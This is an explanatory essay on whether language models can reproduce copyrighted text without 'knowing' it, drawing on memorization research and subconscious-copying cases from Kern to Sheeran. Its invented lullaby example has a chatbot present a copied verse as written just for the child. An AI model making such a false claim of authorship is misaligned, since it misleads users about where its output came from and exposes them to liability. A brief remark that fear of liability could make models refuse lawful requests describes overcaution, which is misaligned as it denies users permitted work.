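# Can an AI model copy without knowing it, and what would that mean for attributing intent to AI?

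## What it means for a model to copy, to know and to intend

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes produce passages that match text in their training data. If that text is under copyright, the copyright owner may sue. *On Memorization*, a 2026 essay from the copyright policy nonprofit Authors Alliance, reports roughly 100 copyright suits against AI companies in the United States. US courts have long held people liable for copying without knowing it. Whether a model can do the same depends on what copying, knowing and intending mean for a model. It also depends on whose knowledge matters when a company built the model and somebody else typed the request.

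In an invented case, a parent asks a chatbot to write a lullaby for a daughter who is afraid of the dark. The chatbot produces a sixty-word verse that is identical, apart from two or three small changes, to a verse of a song still under copyright. Below the verse is a statement that the chatbot wrote it just for her. The parent has never heard the song and did not mention it in the request, and the chatbot did not have web search switched on.

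Music publishers have made similar complaints. In a suit against Anthropic, the developer of Claude, they alleged that Claude answered a request for a song about the death of Buddy Holly with lines from Don McLean's "American Pie", although the request did not name that song (Complete Music Update, 2024). In a newer suit over lyrics, Sony and Warner seek up to $150,000 for each song the court finds Anthropic infringed (Fortune, 2026).

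### How a passage comes out of the weights

A language model is a mathematical function that depends on billions of numbers called weights. Its input is text split into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. For any sequence of tokens x₁ … xₙ₋₁, a model with weights θ gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, written P_θ(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁).

The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. The U.S. Copyright Office's 2025 report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3 Generative AI Training* illustrates this with a line from *Pride and Prejudice*: "There are few people in England, I suppose". The training program has the model predict each token from the ones before it, compares the prediction with what Jane Austen wrote, and shifts the weights slightly so that "people" becomes more probable after "There are few". It does this at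 every position in the passage, then does the same for an enormous number of other passages.

To generate text, a sampling procedure picks one token from the distribution and adds it to the text so far. The model then uses the longer text to make the next prediction. *The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2025), an essay that explains memorization to lawyers, gives the example of a model trained on fairy tales, which will probably continue "once upon a" with "time".

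A model can predict the next word correctly because the context suggests it or because the model has learned that particular text. The Copyright Office points out that a reader who has never opened *A Tale of Two Cities* could still guess the word after "it was the age of wisdom, it was the age of", because the pattern suggests an opposite. Noam Chomsky, however, wrote "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" to be grammatical but meaningless. The Copyright Office reports that when researchers tested this sentence on Meta's Llama 3, the model gave "green" a 20% probability after "Colorless" and every later word a probability above 90%. Neither grammar nor meaning makes "furiously" that likely, so the model had evidently learned the sentence itself.

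A whole passage can come back in the same way. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(passage) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

A sixty-word verse is about eighty tokens. If sampling follows the model's probabilities exactly and each correct token has a probability of 0.9, the full verse appears about once in 4,600 tries. At 0.99, it appears in about 45 tries out of 100. A modest increase in each token's probability, which repeated exposure to one text can cause, therefore makes the model much more likely to reproduce the whole verse. The Copyright Office lists duplicates in the training data among the factors that affect memorization, and the words of a popular song may well appear on dozens of websites.

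The system never opens a file of lyrics during this process. It generates the sentence about having written the verse for the child in the same way, token by token. A friendly reply to such a request would contain that kind of sentence, but nothing in the procedure makes it a report on where the verse came from.

Many chatbots can also retrieve text from outside the model, by running a search or querying a database that the developer has filled in advance. They place this text in the prompt alside the user's question, and the model generates its answer with both as input. Had the parent's chatbot fetched a lyrics page, the words would have been in the prompt, probably with a title and a web address. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann note in *Talkin’ ’Bout AI Generation*, a study of copyright at each stage of building and using these systems, that a service with detailed logs could show whether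 the content came from a user or from such a tool. With search switched off, the logs contain no fetched page, and anyone who wants to know where the verse came from has to work it out from the training data, the weights and the output.

### Memorization, regurgitation and extraction

Lawyers and engineers have used "memorization" so loosely that they misunderstand each other, so Cooper and Grimmelmann set out definitions. A model has memorized a text when a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece of training data can be reconstructed from the model. Memorization is therefore a capacity that the model acquires in training, before anyone uses it. Regurgitation is the appearance of memorized text in an output, whatever the user intended. Extraction is the narrower case in which a user or researcher deliberately tries to get the memorized text out and succeeds.

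If the lullaby came from the training data, it is regurgitation rather than extraction, because the parent wanted something new. This difference mattered in court when the *New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 over near-verbatim articles. OpenAI answered that the newspaper had manipulated its models and that such misuse was not typical user activity. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that a prompt can bring out a memorized text only if the text is already in the model.

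Ordinary prompts also produce such text. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave chatbots of that year everyday writing tasks and searched ten terabytes of web text for exact matches to the output. On average, 7% to 15% of a model's output consisted of matching strings of at least 50 characters. Many strings of that length are stock phrases, so longer matches are better evidence of copying. Such matches were rare, with about 2.5% of outputs containing one of 100 characters and about 0.01% containing one of 1,000. Expository writing produced at least three times as much overlap as creative writing. By these figures, a match as long as the lullaby, roughly 300 characters, would be unusual in a creative task, but with many millions of users, unusual matches happen daily. Aerni and colleagues also describe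 users in the parent's position, who take the output for new text and may pass it on and face consequences they did not foresee.

A match has to be long to be strong evidence of memorization. The usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words, according to *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026), and the match here is sixty words. Cooper adds that the prompt must not have supplied the words, since a chatbot told to repeat a sentence will repeat it whether or not it was in the training data. The parent's prompt supplied none of the sixty words.

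### What a US copyright claim requires

In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), the Supreme Court named two elements of infringement: ownership of a valid copyright, and copying of original elements of the work. "Copying" here covers two findings. Copying in fact means that the later work actually derives from the earlier one, and substantial similarity means that it takes enough protected expression to count.

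Direct proof of copying in fact, such as a confession, is rare, so plaintiffs usually rely on two kinds of indirect evidence, as Lee and colleagues explain. They show that the defendant had access to the work, meaning a reasonable opportunity to encounter it, and they point to similarities that are hard to explain without copying. The defendant can answer with an innocent explanation. For instance, the lullaby and the protected song might both borrow from a much older nursery rhyme, or they might match by chance. Independent creation is a complete defense, however close the match. Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1936 that if a man who had never known Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" somehow composed it anew, he would be its author.

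To assess substantial similarity, a court must then set aside what copyright does not protect. A lullaby contains a lot of this material, such as the idea of a child falling asleep under the stars and the stock phrases that go with it. The remaining similarity must be in the songwriter's own choice and arrangement of words. That is probably not hard to show with sixty nearly identical words in the same order, but it is a separate finding from copying in fact.

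Memorization is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for infringement, as Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*. Reciting a memorized poem does not infringe if the poem's copyright has expired. A story can infringe by taking a novel's characters and plot without repeating any of the novel's sentences. Even when a model outputs protected expression, an exception such as fair use may excuse it. Haviv and colleagues also object to attributing the output to the model alone, because the user starts the process and a specific prompt may supply much of the result. That objection is strong when a researcher enters half a page of a novel to get the next half, but very weak when a parent asks for a lullaby.

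Direct infringement requires neither knowledge nor intent, so sincere ignorance is no excuse for making a copy. Liability depends on whose conduct caused the copy, and for a chatbot Lee and colleagues see three plausible answers. If a user asks for two named Disney characters, the user looks like the direct infringer and the company looks like a shop that rents out photocopiers. If a user asks only for "heroic princesses" and gets those same characters, the company looks more like the infringer. If a user requests a sequel from a service built to write sequels to popular films, both may be direct infringers. The lullaby request resembles the one for princesses. Knowledge and intent matter when a plaintiff tries to hold one party responsible for another's infringement. Contributory liability requires knowledge of the infringement, and inducement requires an intent to cause it.

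### Four questions about any copier

Everyday talk of "knowing copying" runs together several facts that can come apart:

1. Derivation: did the text come from the earlier work?
2. Familiarity: did the copier register it as something met before?
3. Source knowledge: did the copier have information about which work it came from?
4. Aim: was reproducing the text something the copier was trying to do?

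These combinations are common among people. A songwriter who writes down a tune heard years ago, believing it to be new, has derived it without any sense of familiarity. Someone humming a melody may be sure of having heard it but unable to say where. This is familiarity without source knowledge. It is also possible to aim at a text and fail to reproduce it, as when a user asks for the words of a song by title and the model returns plausible verses that appear in no song.

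Lee and colleagues give an example that splits the list in another place. A user asked the image generator Midjourney for "a golden robot which is not c3po" and received a picture resembling C-3PO. That user knew the source perfectly well and had asked for something else. (One can suspect the user of guessing what would happen, and Lee and colleagues do raise this.)

For a model, the last three questions need an answer that does not presuppose a human mind. One option is to ask about functional states, which are defined by how they guide behavior, without claiming that the model has conscious experience. Familiarity would then be some internal difference between producing text seen in training and producing new text. Some writers reject this approach and hold that only people can have the knowledge and intent that matter in law. The questions can be asked either way, and in the lullaby case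 the answers differ between parties.

| | The model | The parent | The developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivation | Likely, given sixty matching words that the prompt did not supply | Only through the model: a printout of the verse would be a copy at one remove | Yes, if the developer copied the song into its training data |
| Familiarity | Open; the output alone cannot settle it | No | Perhaps nobody at the company has ever noticed this song |
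| Source knowledge | Open; the model might or might not be able to name the song | No | The training files may identify it, whether or not anyone has looked |
| Aim | Open; the verse may be a by-product of answering the request | No, the parent wanted a new lullaby | Probably not this verse, though training did reward predicting its exact words |

The line about writing the verse for the child doesn't fill in any of the open cells. If the verse came from the song, the line is false, but we would expect a false claim of authorship whether or not the system had a trace of the source.

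The entries can also change independently of each other. Suppose the parent had typed the song's title and asked for the lyrics. The weights would be the same, and the model might return the same sixty words, with the same origin in the training data. But the parent would now have source knowledge and an aim, the event would count as extraction, and the title in the prompt would give the model information about the source that it didn't have before.

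## How copyright law treats people who copy without knowing it

US courts have held since 1924 that a songwriter who mistakes a remembered tune for a new one infringes copyright. Lawyers call this subconscious copying. Sincerely believing the tune is original is not a defense, although it can reduce what the songwriter owes and rules out a criminal conviction. The leading cases all concern popular songs, perhaps because people hear such songs without choosing to and a hit earns enough to be worth a lawsuit.

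### Three songwriters

In the early 1920s the composer Jerome Kern wrote a song called "Kalua". Fred Fisher, who owned the copyright in a recent hit, "Dardanella", sued over the accompaniment. Both songs repeated the same short bass figure over and over, which musicians call an ostinato. The defendants searched earlier popular music and found neither that figure nor any other ostinato accompaniment.

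Kern swore that he had not been aware of borrowing anything. Judge Learned Hand believed him, partly because of the impression he made and partly because he had little to gain. Hand thought the bass line had not mattered much to the success of "Dardanella", and that a well-known composer would lose business if a court found him to be a pirate. But the two figures were identical, and Kern had certainly heard "Dardanella" often and not long before. Hand wrote that "everything registers somewhere in our memories" and that Kern had probably followed the older song unconsciously, since he could see no other explanation for the match. Charles Cronin has annotated the opinion for an online archive of music disputes at George Washington University.

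Hand reasoned that this was enough for infringement because copyright is an absolute right against copying and civil wrongs seldom depend on the wrongdoer's purpose. It was "no excuse that in so doing his memory has played him a trick". But he clearly thought the suit was a waste of time. "Dardanella" was no longer popular when "Kalua" appeared, so Fisher had lost nothing, and Hand awarded $250 only because that was the statutory minimum at the time.

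The next famous case, over George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord" (1970), involved far more money. "He's So Fine", a number one hit for the Chiffons in 1963, consists mostly of a three-note phrase sung four times, then a five-note phrase sung four times, with an extra grace note in the second round of the five-note phrase. Harrison's song has the first phrase four times and the second three times, with the same grace note in the same place and identical harmonies. Each phrase was common property, but Harrison's own expert conceded that he had never come across this sequence of them anywhere else.

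Harrison testified that the song began backstage in Copenhagen, when he sang "Hallelujah" and "Hare Krishna" over two guitar chords. He and the singer Billy Preston developed it about a week later in a London studio. In *Bright Tunes Music Corp. v. Harrisongs Music, Ltd* (1976), Judge Richard Owen questioned Harrison at length and accepted that neither man had been conscious of using the older song. Owen wrote that Harrison tried combinations of notes until one pleased him, and that it pleased him because "his subconscious knew it already had worked" in a song he no longer remembered.

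No witness could have testified to subconscious copying. Owen was not even sure whose subconscious was involved, since Preston might have supplied the second phrase and the grace note, but he called this immaterial in a footnote. His finding of copying rests on the match between the two songs and on the fact that both men knew the earlier hit. The subconscious explanation reconciles that finding with Harrison's honesty but adds no evidence for it.

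Five years later, in *ABKCO Music, Inc. v. Harrisongs Music*, Owen (1981) put the net earnings of "My Sweet Lord" at $2,133,316. He attributed three-quarters of them, or $1,599,987, to the music and the rest to the words and Harrison's fame. Harrison did not have to pay all of the music's share, because his former business manager, Allen Klein, had meanwhile bought the copyright in "He's So Fine", and the claim with it, for $587,000. Owen held that Klein could not profit from acting against a former client and limited the recovery to the purchase price plus interest.

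On appeal, Harrison's lawyers pointed out that Kern had written "Kalua" soon after hearing "Dardanella", whereas about six years separated "My Sweet Lord" from "He's So Fine". Judge Pierce (1983), in *ABKCO Music Inc. v. Harrisongs Music, Ltd*, was not persuaded. Harrison had admitted hearing "He's So Fine" in the early sixties, and the song's popularity would have supported a finding of access even without the admission. Pierce distinguished a 1940 case in which the defendant won although the two tunes were substantially identical. In that case, the theme was trite, the earlier song had had very little publicity, and the court believed the defendant's denial of ever hearing it.

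Michael Bolton and Andrew Goldmark never admitted hearing the song they lost to. They wrote "Love Is a Wonderful Thing" in 1990. The Isley Brothers had recorded a song of the same title in 1964. It came out as a single in 1966, never entered the top 100, and did not appear on an album or compact disc until 1991. The plaintiff therefore had to build its case for access from circumstances:

- Bolton grew up in Connecticut listening to rhythm and blues, and sang covers of such songs in a band as a youth.
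- Disc jockeys testified that they had played the Isleys' song on radio and television, including on programs that they said reached the area where he lived.
- Ronald Isley testified that Bolton, on meeting him in 1988, said "I have all his stuff."
- On a tape of the writing session, Bolton asked Goldmark whether the song they were composing was Marvin Gaye's "Some Kind of Wonderful".

Bolton had offered the tape himself, to show that he and Goldmark had written the song independently. The trial court thought a jury could take the question to mean that he sensed the song came from somewhere but named the wrong source. That would be familiarity without knowledge of the source, and the question is the closest thing to direct evidence of it in any of these cases. But a careful songwriter might ask the same question about a tune that merely sounds like its genre.

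Three experts on rhythm and blues, including the Motown songwriter Lamont Dozier, said for the defense that they had never heard of the Isleys' song. The defense also pointed out that the Copyright Office had 129 registered songs with that title. The jury still found infringement. Judge Nelson (2000) upheld the verdict in *Three Boys Music Corporation v. Michael Bolton*, but wrote that "we might not reach the same conclusion as the jury regarding access". The award was $5.4 million, of which Sony Music owed about $4.2 million and Bolton about $930,000. According to Cronin, it was the largest award in a music plagiarism case up to then.

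Hand knew that Kern had heard "Dardanella" and used the idea of subconscious memory to explain how an honest man could have copied it. In Bolton's case, the plaintiff instead used the idea to make up for the lack of any proof that Bolton had heard the song.

### Why ignorance is no defense

Hand's example of the man who composes Keats's ode anew shows that liability depends on where the words came from. In a passage that *There's No Such Thing as Independent Creation* (Buccafusco, 2023) quotes in full, Hand adds that if the man copyrighted his poem, others might not copy it, "though they might of course copy Keats's". Suppose that two printers publish the ode, one working from a volume of Keats and the other from the new man's manuscript. Their pages are identical, yet only the second printer infringes. A court could not identify the infringer by comparing the pages and would have to find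 out where each printer got the words.

In Kern's case, the defendants had found an arrangement of Weber's "Mermaid Song," outside popular music, that used nearly the same bass figure in the same way. They argued that this earlier piece invalidated Fisher's copyright. Hand disagreed because nothing suggested that the composer of "Dardanella" had taken the figure from it. Although the three bass figures were nearly identical, Hand found only one instance of copying, Kern's from "Dardanella."

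A person's memory can provide this link even if the person doesn't notice. By the same reasoning, a court could trace the chatbot's lullaby to the protected song without deciding whether anything in the model registered the words as familiar.

Harrison's lawyers objected that liability for unconscious copying brings copyright too close to patent law, under which an independent inventor can infringe. Pierce saw no conflict with the freedom to create independently, because the forgetful copier has used the earlier work. He also quoted a treatise that compares innocent infringement with conversion, the civil wrong of treating another person's goods as one's own. Someone who takes the wrong coat from a restaurant still has to give it back. Pierce's practical reason for rejecting a defense of innocent intent was that it would create problems of proof that "could substantially undermine" the protection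 Congress meant to give.

### Where the copier's state of mind matters

Once a court has found infringement, it has to decide what the infringer owes, and here awareness counts. A US copyright owner can claim its actual losses together with the infringer's profits. Alternatively, it can choose statutory damages, which the court sets within limits laid down in section 504(c) of the Copyright Act. The limits apply to each infringed work:

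| The infringer's state of mind | Statutory damages per work | Who must prove that state of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent: was not aware, and had no reason to believe, that the act was an infringement | The court may go as low as $200 | The infringer |
| Ordinary: neither side proves innocence or willfulness | $750 to $30,000 | Nobody |
| Willful | The court may go as high as $150,000 | The copyright owner |

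The $150,000 per song that Sony and Warner seek from Anthropic is the maximum for willful infringement. A person who has forgotten the source is not a willful infringer, but will often fail to qualify as an innocent one. An innocent infringer must have had "no reason to believe" they were infringing, which is a stricter condition than not believing it. A court might well find that a professional songwriter had reason to check a tune that resembled a former number one. If the defendant had access to published copies that carried a copyright notice, the statute generally bars the court from giving any weight to a claim of innocence when it sets damages, even if the defendant has forgotten the notice.

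Whether a defendant knew they were copying can also change an award of profits. Owen noted that if Harrison had copied deliberately, he would have awarded the song's entire earnings, with no deduction for the words or for Harrison's name. Because the copying was unconscious, he deducted $533,329. Pierce likewise allowed that innocence might affect the remedy but not liability.

Unlike civil liability, criminal liability requires willful infringement. Hand remarked in 1924 that Kern's excuse might therefore succeed against an indictment. Section 506 of the present Act also requires a further element, such as a motive of financial gain or copies worth more than $1,000 made or distributed within 180 days. It specifies that evidence of reproduction or distribution alone does not prove willfulness.

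In the lullaby example, these provisions concern the parent and the developer, because a court can order only a person or a company to pay damages. The parent did not know the song and would have a good claim to the lowest tier of damages. It is harder to say what a company knows when it has collected millions of texts that no employee has read.

### The British insistence on a causal link

English courts accept that a person can infringe without meaning to, but they demand more proof of copying than American courts do. The leading case, *Francis Day & Hunter Ltd v Bron* (1963), concerned "Why", a song by Peter de Angelis, and "In a Little Spanish Town", a song from 1926. Sipio, Cason and Müllensiefen describe how the older song's publishers had exploited it through sheet music, records and broadcasts, and how it had stayed popular. Under the American approach, this would have been strong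 evidence of access. The trial judge nevertheless dismissed the claim, and Willmer, Upjohn and Diplock upheld his decision on appeal.

A summary of *Francis Day and Hunter Ltd v Bron* quotes Lord Justice Willmer as satisfied that the two songs were similar enough for infringement if de Angelis had copied. The claim failed because the claimants had not shown that he was familiar with the older song and that his own came from it.

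Zacaroli (2022), in *Sheeran & Ors v Chokri & Ors*, applied the same test to "Shape of You". Sami Chokri and Ross O'Donoghue said that Ed Sheeran had taken a phrase from their song "Oh Why", either deliberately or subconsciously. Both songs have a short chant ("Oh I" in one, "Oh why" in the other) that climbs the first four notes of the minor pentatonic scale. After Chokri and O'Donoghue notified the society that collects performance royalties, it suspended payments for "Shape of You". Sheeran and his co-writers then asked the court to declare that they had not infringed. According to Cronin, £20 million in royalties was at stake.

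The case depended partly on who had to prove what. Zacaroli explained that when a claimant alleges deliberate copying, proof of access and sufficient similarity can shift the burden to the defendant, who must then produce evidence of another origin. An allegation of subconscious copying doesn't shift the burden in this way, and the court decides on all the evidence. Under either allegation, the defendant must have seen or heard the earlier work. Zacaroli noted that tens of thousands of songs go online every day, so the fact that a song is online cannot by itself show that the defendant heard it.

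He made the final decision using a list of factors from the trial judge in *Francis Day*. A court considers how familiar the composer was with the earlier work, how memorable that work is, how similar the two works are, how likely a coincidence would be, and what other influences the composer had. It also considers the quality of the composer's own evidence about whether the earlier work was in his mind. In Britain, a composer's sincerity can therefore help persuade a judge that no copying took place, though it does not excuse copying. Sincerity did not have this role in Kern's case.

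Zacaroli then looked for other places the phrase could have come from. The same rise and fall runs through the rest of "Shape of You", in both the chorus and the verse leading up to it. He took this as an important sign that the phrase came from the song itself, particularly as nobody was claiming by the end of the trial that Sheeran's two co-writers had copied anything. He also found that the two phrases differed in mood and stress, because the one in "Oh Why" begins with a short rest that puts the emphasis on "why". IRIS Merlin reports that he declared there had been neither deliberate nor subconscious copying.

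An Ontario court had followed similar reasoning in 1982. According to a case note from George Washington University Law School, the judge found two melodies remarkably similar but refused to infer unconscious copying because the defendants had never come across the plaintiff or his work.

Bolton would probably have won in London, because no one proved that he had heard the Isleys' song. Harrison, who had admitted hearing "He's So Fine", would have had a much weaker case. The song's British publisher sued him in England, and he settled in 1977 for 40% of the past and future UK earnings of "My Sweet Lord".

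### Can people really copy without noticing?

Psychologists use the term cryptomnesia for mistaking a memory for a new idea. Buccafusco retells Carl Jung's example, a passage in Nietzsche that matched an old sailor's yarn. Nietzsche's sister confirmed that he had read the story as a child.

Alan Brown and Dana Murphy tested the idea in 1989. People sat in groups of four and took turns naming members of a category, such as sports or musical instruments. Each person then tried to recall their own items, and after that to think of new ones that nobody had mentioned. Brown and Murphy told participants not to repeat one another, but they still did so in roughly 3% to 9% of responses, depending on the task. They were most likely to copy the person who had spoken just before them.

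Later work explains these errors largely through source memory, which is memory for where information came from. People can remember an idea but not its origin, and if they don't stop to think about where it came from, they may believe it is new. In a 1997 study by Richard Marsh, Joshua Landau and Jason Hicks, people plagiarized less when the task made them consider where their ideas came from. Louisa-Jayne Stark, Timothy Perfect and Stephen Newstead found in 2005 that people who had tried to improve someone else's idea were much more likely to remember it later as their own. Songwriters do this kind of work, and Harrison spent about a week developing his opening phrase. Buccafusco cites research in which people made the opposite mistake and credited others with their own ideas.

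A memory can also affect behavior without coming to mind. In *Does That Sound Familiar?* (2008), Christopher Jaeger describes H.M., a patient who lost the ability to form new long-term memories after brain surgery in 1953. H.M. got better at a puzzle with practice, although he could not remember doing it before. Later studies of such patients gave mixed results. Jaeger suggests that songs, pictures and phrases can influence a creator in the same way.

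This research makes it easier to believe Kern and Harrison, but a court can't use it to estimate how likely it is that a given match between two songs came from unconscious copying. Brown and Murphy's participants repeated single words they had heard minutes earlier, and nobody can run the same experiment on a melody over twenty-five years.

Modern psychology also gives less support to Hand's remark that everything registers somewhere. Buccafusco traces that idea to Freud, who saw memories as permanent marks on the unconscious mind. Researchers now think that much of what people see and hear never enters memory, and that memories fade, especially when unused. This matters far more for Bolton, who at best had heard a minor single for a few weeks as a teenager, than for Kern, who had heard "Dardanella" again and again just before he wrote "Kalua".

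### Should the rule change?

Buccafusco concludes that independent creation, as copyright law conceives of it, does not exist. The law treats originating and copying as separate mental events, but brain imaging and behavioral studies suggest that people draw on memories of particular experiences whenever they generate new ideas. If so, a court that asks whether a songwriter created or remembered a song is relying on a distinction that doesn't exist in the mind. Authors often can't tell which they did, and jurors are no better able to tell.

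He adds that courts apply the distinction unevenly. A plaintiff who registers a song gets a presumption that it is original, though nobody has checked whether the plaintiff half remembered parts of it from other songs. A defendant who had access to a similar song has to account for the similarity. *Italian Book Co. v. Rossi* (Thacher, 1928) shows how a plaintiff's song can mix memory with invention. On a long voyage, a Sicilian sailor sang what he could remember of old folk songs, improvised the rest, and claimed the result as his own composition. It was then copyrighted on his application.

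The complaint about uneven treatment is convincing, but "does not exist" goes further than the evidence. Drawing on a lifetime of songs is different from reproducing a long stretch of one of them, even if no sharp line separates the two. Buccafusco himself gives a clear example of independent creation. The hip-hop group Wu-Tang Clan made only one copy of an album, and he has never heard it, so if he wrote a song like one of its tracks, he would have to have created it independently. He does show that courts often cannot tell whether copying happened. He also admits that the memory research supports two opposite readings. Innocent matches may be more common than courts assume because people forget so much, or rarer because all creation relies on memory.

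Buccafusco would prefer the law to ask only whether a new work differs enough from earlier ones, not whether it was copied. Hand's imaginary poet, who composes Keats's ode without ever having known it, would then lose his protection. Buccafusco accepts this because a society that already has the ode gains nothing from a second one. But if similarity alone decided infringement, people could be liable for producing something similar to a work they had never encountered, which seems harsher than the rule he wants to replace.

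In *AI, Originality, and Creativity* (2024), the lawyer and programmer Damien Riehl objects to the burden of proof because a songwriter cannot prove never having heard a tune in a grocery store. He adds that there are fewer tunes than people think. Eight notes allow about 68 billion twelve-note melodies, most of them unpleasant. Riehl and a colleague wrote a program that generated billions of melodies, and their first dataset contained 8,128 instances of one that a jury had found Katy Perry liable for copying, though the judge later overturned the verdict. Riehl would require plaintiffs to produce evidence of actual access. His main example does not fit this complaint, because he says Harrison denied hearing "He's So Fine", when Harrison admitted it. Bolton's case fits much better. Riehl limits the argument to music because he thinks the chance of accidentally writing the same paragraph as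 somebody else is close to zero.

Under Jaeger's proposal, courts would still ask whether a defendant copied. They would presume that a copier acted consciously, but a copier who rebutted that presumption would escape liability. Jaeger argues that the law cannot deter people from doing something they do not know they are doing. He also finds it unfair that a painter who once glimpsed a similar picture may owe damages while one who never saw it owes nothing, although both worked equally hard and honestly.

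The presumption is meant to address Pierce's worry about proof. Any infringer can claim to have forgotten, and the plaintiff can't observe what the infringer remembers. If the infringer has to prove the claim, a bare denial is not enough, but it's hard to say what would be. Hand believed Kern because Kern was already successful and had little to gain from a stolen bass line. An unknown songwriter with more to gain might be just as honest but couldn't offer that evidence. Buccafusco doubts that abandoning the doctrine would help either. If courts excused everyone who refused to confess, they would have to excuse even blatant copying. If they inferred conscious copying from access and similarity, they would reach the same results as they do now.

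Jaeger's point about deterrence is also weaker than it looks. Songwriters cannot choose what they remember, but liability gives them a reason to think about where a tune came from before they decide whether to release it. Riehl calls songwriters lucky when a co-writer notices the resemblance in time to change the tune. The 1997 experiment suggests that people catch some of these errors when they stop to think about sources.

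A complete defense would also let copiers keep the money they made from the copied work. Owen found that about $1.6 million of the earnings of "My Sweet Lord" came from a tune that Ronald Mack had written. If forgetting were a complete defense, the owner of Mack's copyright could not have claimed any of that money from Harrison.

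## The view that only people have the relevant knowledge and intent

Kern and Harrison forgot where their tunes came from, but nobody doubted that they had minds. Many lawyers and some philosophers think a language model has no knowledge or intent that could matter in court. They would look for knowledge and intent in the people who build the model, offer it to the public and type the requests.

### Agents without intentions

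In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) start from a gap in the law. Liability often depends on the defendant's intent, for instance in criminal law and in some free speech cases, but present AI systems do not have intentions as humans do. A company that replaced an employee with an AI system might therefore escape liability for the same harm, because nobody had formed the intent that the law requires.

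Ayres and Balkin compare an AI system to an agent, meaning someone who acts on another's behalf. An employer is responsible for what employees do in the course of their work, and also for training or supervising them badly. Ayres and Balkin would hold a company responsible for its AI system in the same way, and they argue that nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they use a program instead of a person.

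Courts already have two ways to handle defendants whose minds they cannot read, or who, like corporations, have no single mind:

- They can ascribe an intention. Someone who fires into a crowd just to hear the bang, knowing that the bullet is almost certain to hit somebody, counts as having meant to hit somebody.
- They can apply an objective standard. A driver who sincerely believes he is driving carefully is still negligent if a reasonable person would have slowed down.

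Under the first strategy, courts would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Under the second, where the law requires a human defendant to have acted knowingly, recklessly or on purpose, courts would instead ask whether the people who designed, maintained and deployed the program took reasonable care. Where the law already demands more than reasonable care, as it does of people who manage money for others, the higher standard would still apply.

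Ayres and Balkin would hold a chatbot's developer liable for carelessness, whereas a newspaper that defames a politician is liable only if it knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. They argue that the law considers people's state of mind in such cases to protect their liberty, citing *Counterman v. Colorado*, in which the Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that a man accused of making online threats understood that his words would frighten people. Justice Kagan explained that without such a requirement, speakers who are unsure what the law allows will censor themselves. This reason does not apply to a model, which has no political liberty to lose and does not censor itself for fear of a lawsuit.

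The company behind an AI model may well fear liability and could make the model refuse lawful requests. Ayres and Balkin favor a negligence standard for defamation by AI partly because it leaves room for useful innovation.

In copyright law, intent matters mainly to damages and to liability for other people's infringements. Ayres and Balkin conclude that nobody can argue that a language model infringed willfully or induced anyone else to infringe. The $150,000 maximum for willful infringement would then depend on the state of mind of a person or a company.

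They also doubt that courts can keep comparing one output with one song when a program can produce an endless supply of both. They propose a safe harbor, under which a company could claim fair use only if it had taken reasonable steps to reduce the risk of infringement. These might include filters that block outputs copying large chunks of training text, filters on prompts that contain unlicensed works, and a procedure for removing content when copyright owners complain. Developers can check outputs for copying because they already have the training texts. GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, lets users block suggestions that match public code.

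In the lullaby case, the parent acted reasonably in asking for a new song. If the developer had no output filter, it would probably lose the safe harbor, since even a fairly simple filter could catch sixty nearly identical words. If it had a good filter that missed the verse, the developer would have a fair use defense and the songwriter would collect nothing from the developer. That is more lenient than the rule Hand applied to Kern, who had to pay $250 although nobody had shown that he was careless. It is also hard to reconcile with the principle that using a program should not lower anyone's duty of care. Ayres and Balkin could reply that no songwriter takes precautions on this scale and that copyright owners as a group would gain from them, but the owner of this song would still be worse off.

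### Who presses the button?

Courts also use the volitional-conduct rule to decide who among the people involved with a machine directly infringed. Under this rule, a direct infringer must be the one whose act caused the copy.

The rule comes from *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995), a federal case in California about an internet provider whose computers automatically copied infringing material that a user had posted. The court wrote that even under strict liability "there should still be some element of volition or causation". According to Copyhype's *Pressing the reset button on volitional conduct* (2026), the judge feared a theory that would make the entire internet liable. He noted that the provider might still be liable for helping its user infringe.

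Later courts extended the rule to companies that did much more than carry data. In *CoStar v. LoopNet* (2004), users uploaded photographs to a site for commercial property listings, and an employee looked at each one and clicked a button to make it visible. The appeals court held, over a strong dissent, that the site was not a direct infringer because the users had started the process. Four years later, *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings*, usually known as *Cablevision*, concerned a cable company that let customers record television programs on its central servers. The court compared the company to a shop that charges customers to use a photocopier. It held that the one making the copy was "the person who actually presses the button", meaning the customer using the remote control.

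William Sagan, a defendant in *ABKCO v. Sagan* (2022), had bought a collection of bootleg concert recordings and knew there was a problem with the licenses. He chose which concerts to sell as downloads and told his chief technology officer to digitize and post them. Music publishers sued over 197 musical works, according to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *ABKCO Music, Inc. v. Sagan* (2022). The appeals court held that Sagan was not directly liable because there was no evidence that he had pressed the button himself.

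IP Update's *When Are Compulsory Copyright Licenses Compulsory?* explains that he could have been vicariously liable because he supervised the copying and profited from it, but the publishers had not made that claim. The recording industry's trade association and other copyright groups filed a brief urging the Supreme Court to hear the case (RIAA, 2023). They objected that the decision protects an owner who stands beside an employee and orders the copying. The Court declined to hear it.

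Judges disagree about whether "volition" is a state of mind, as the word suggests. In *Perfect 10 v. Giganews* (2017), the Ninth Circuit held that it means proximate causation, not an act of willing or choosing. Proximate causation requires a cause to be significant enough for the law to hold someone responsible for the result. Two senior judges disagreed about the meaning of volition in *BWP Media v. Polyvore* (2019). Jon Newman thought it was causation under another name, while John Walker, who had written *Cablevision*, insisted that they were different.

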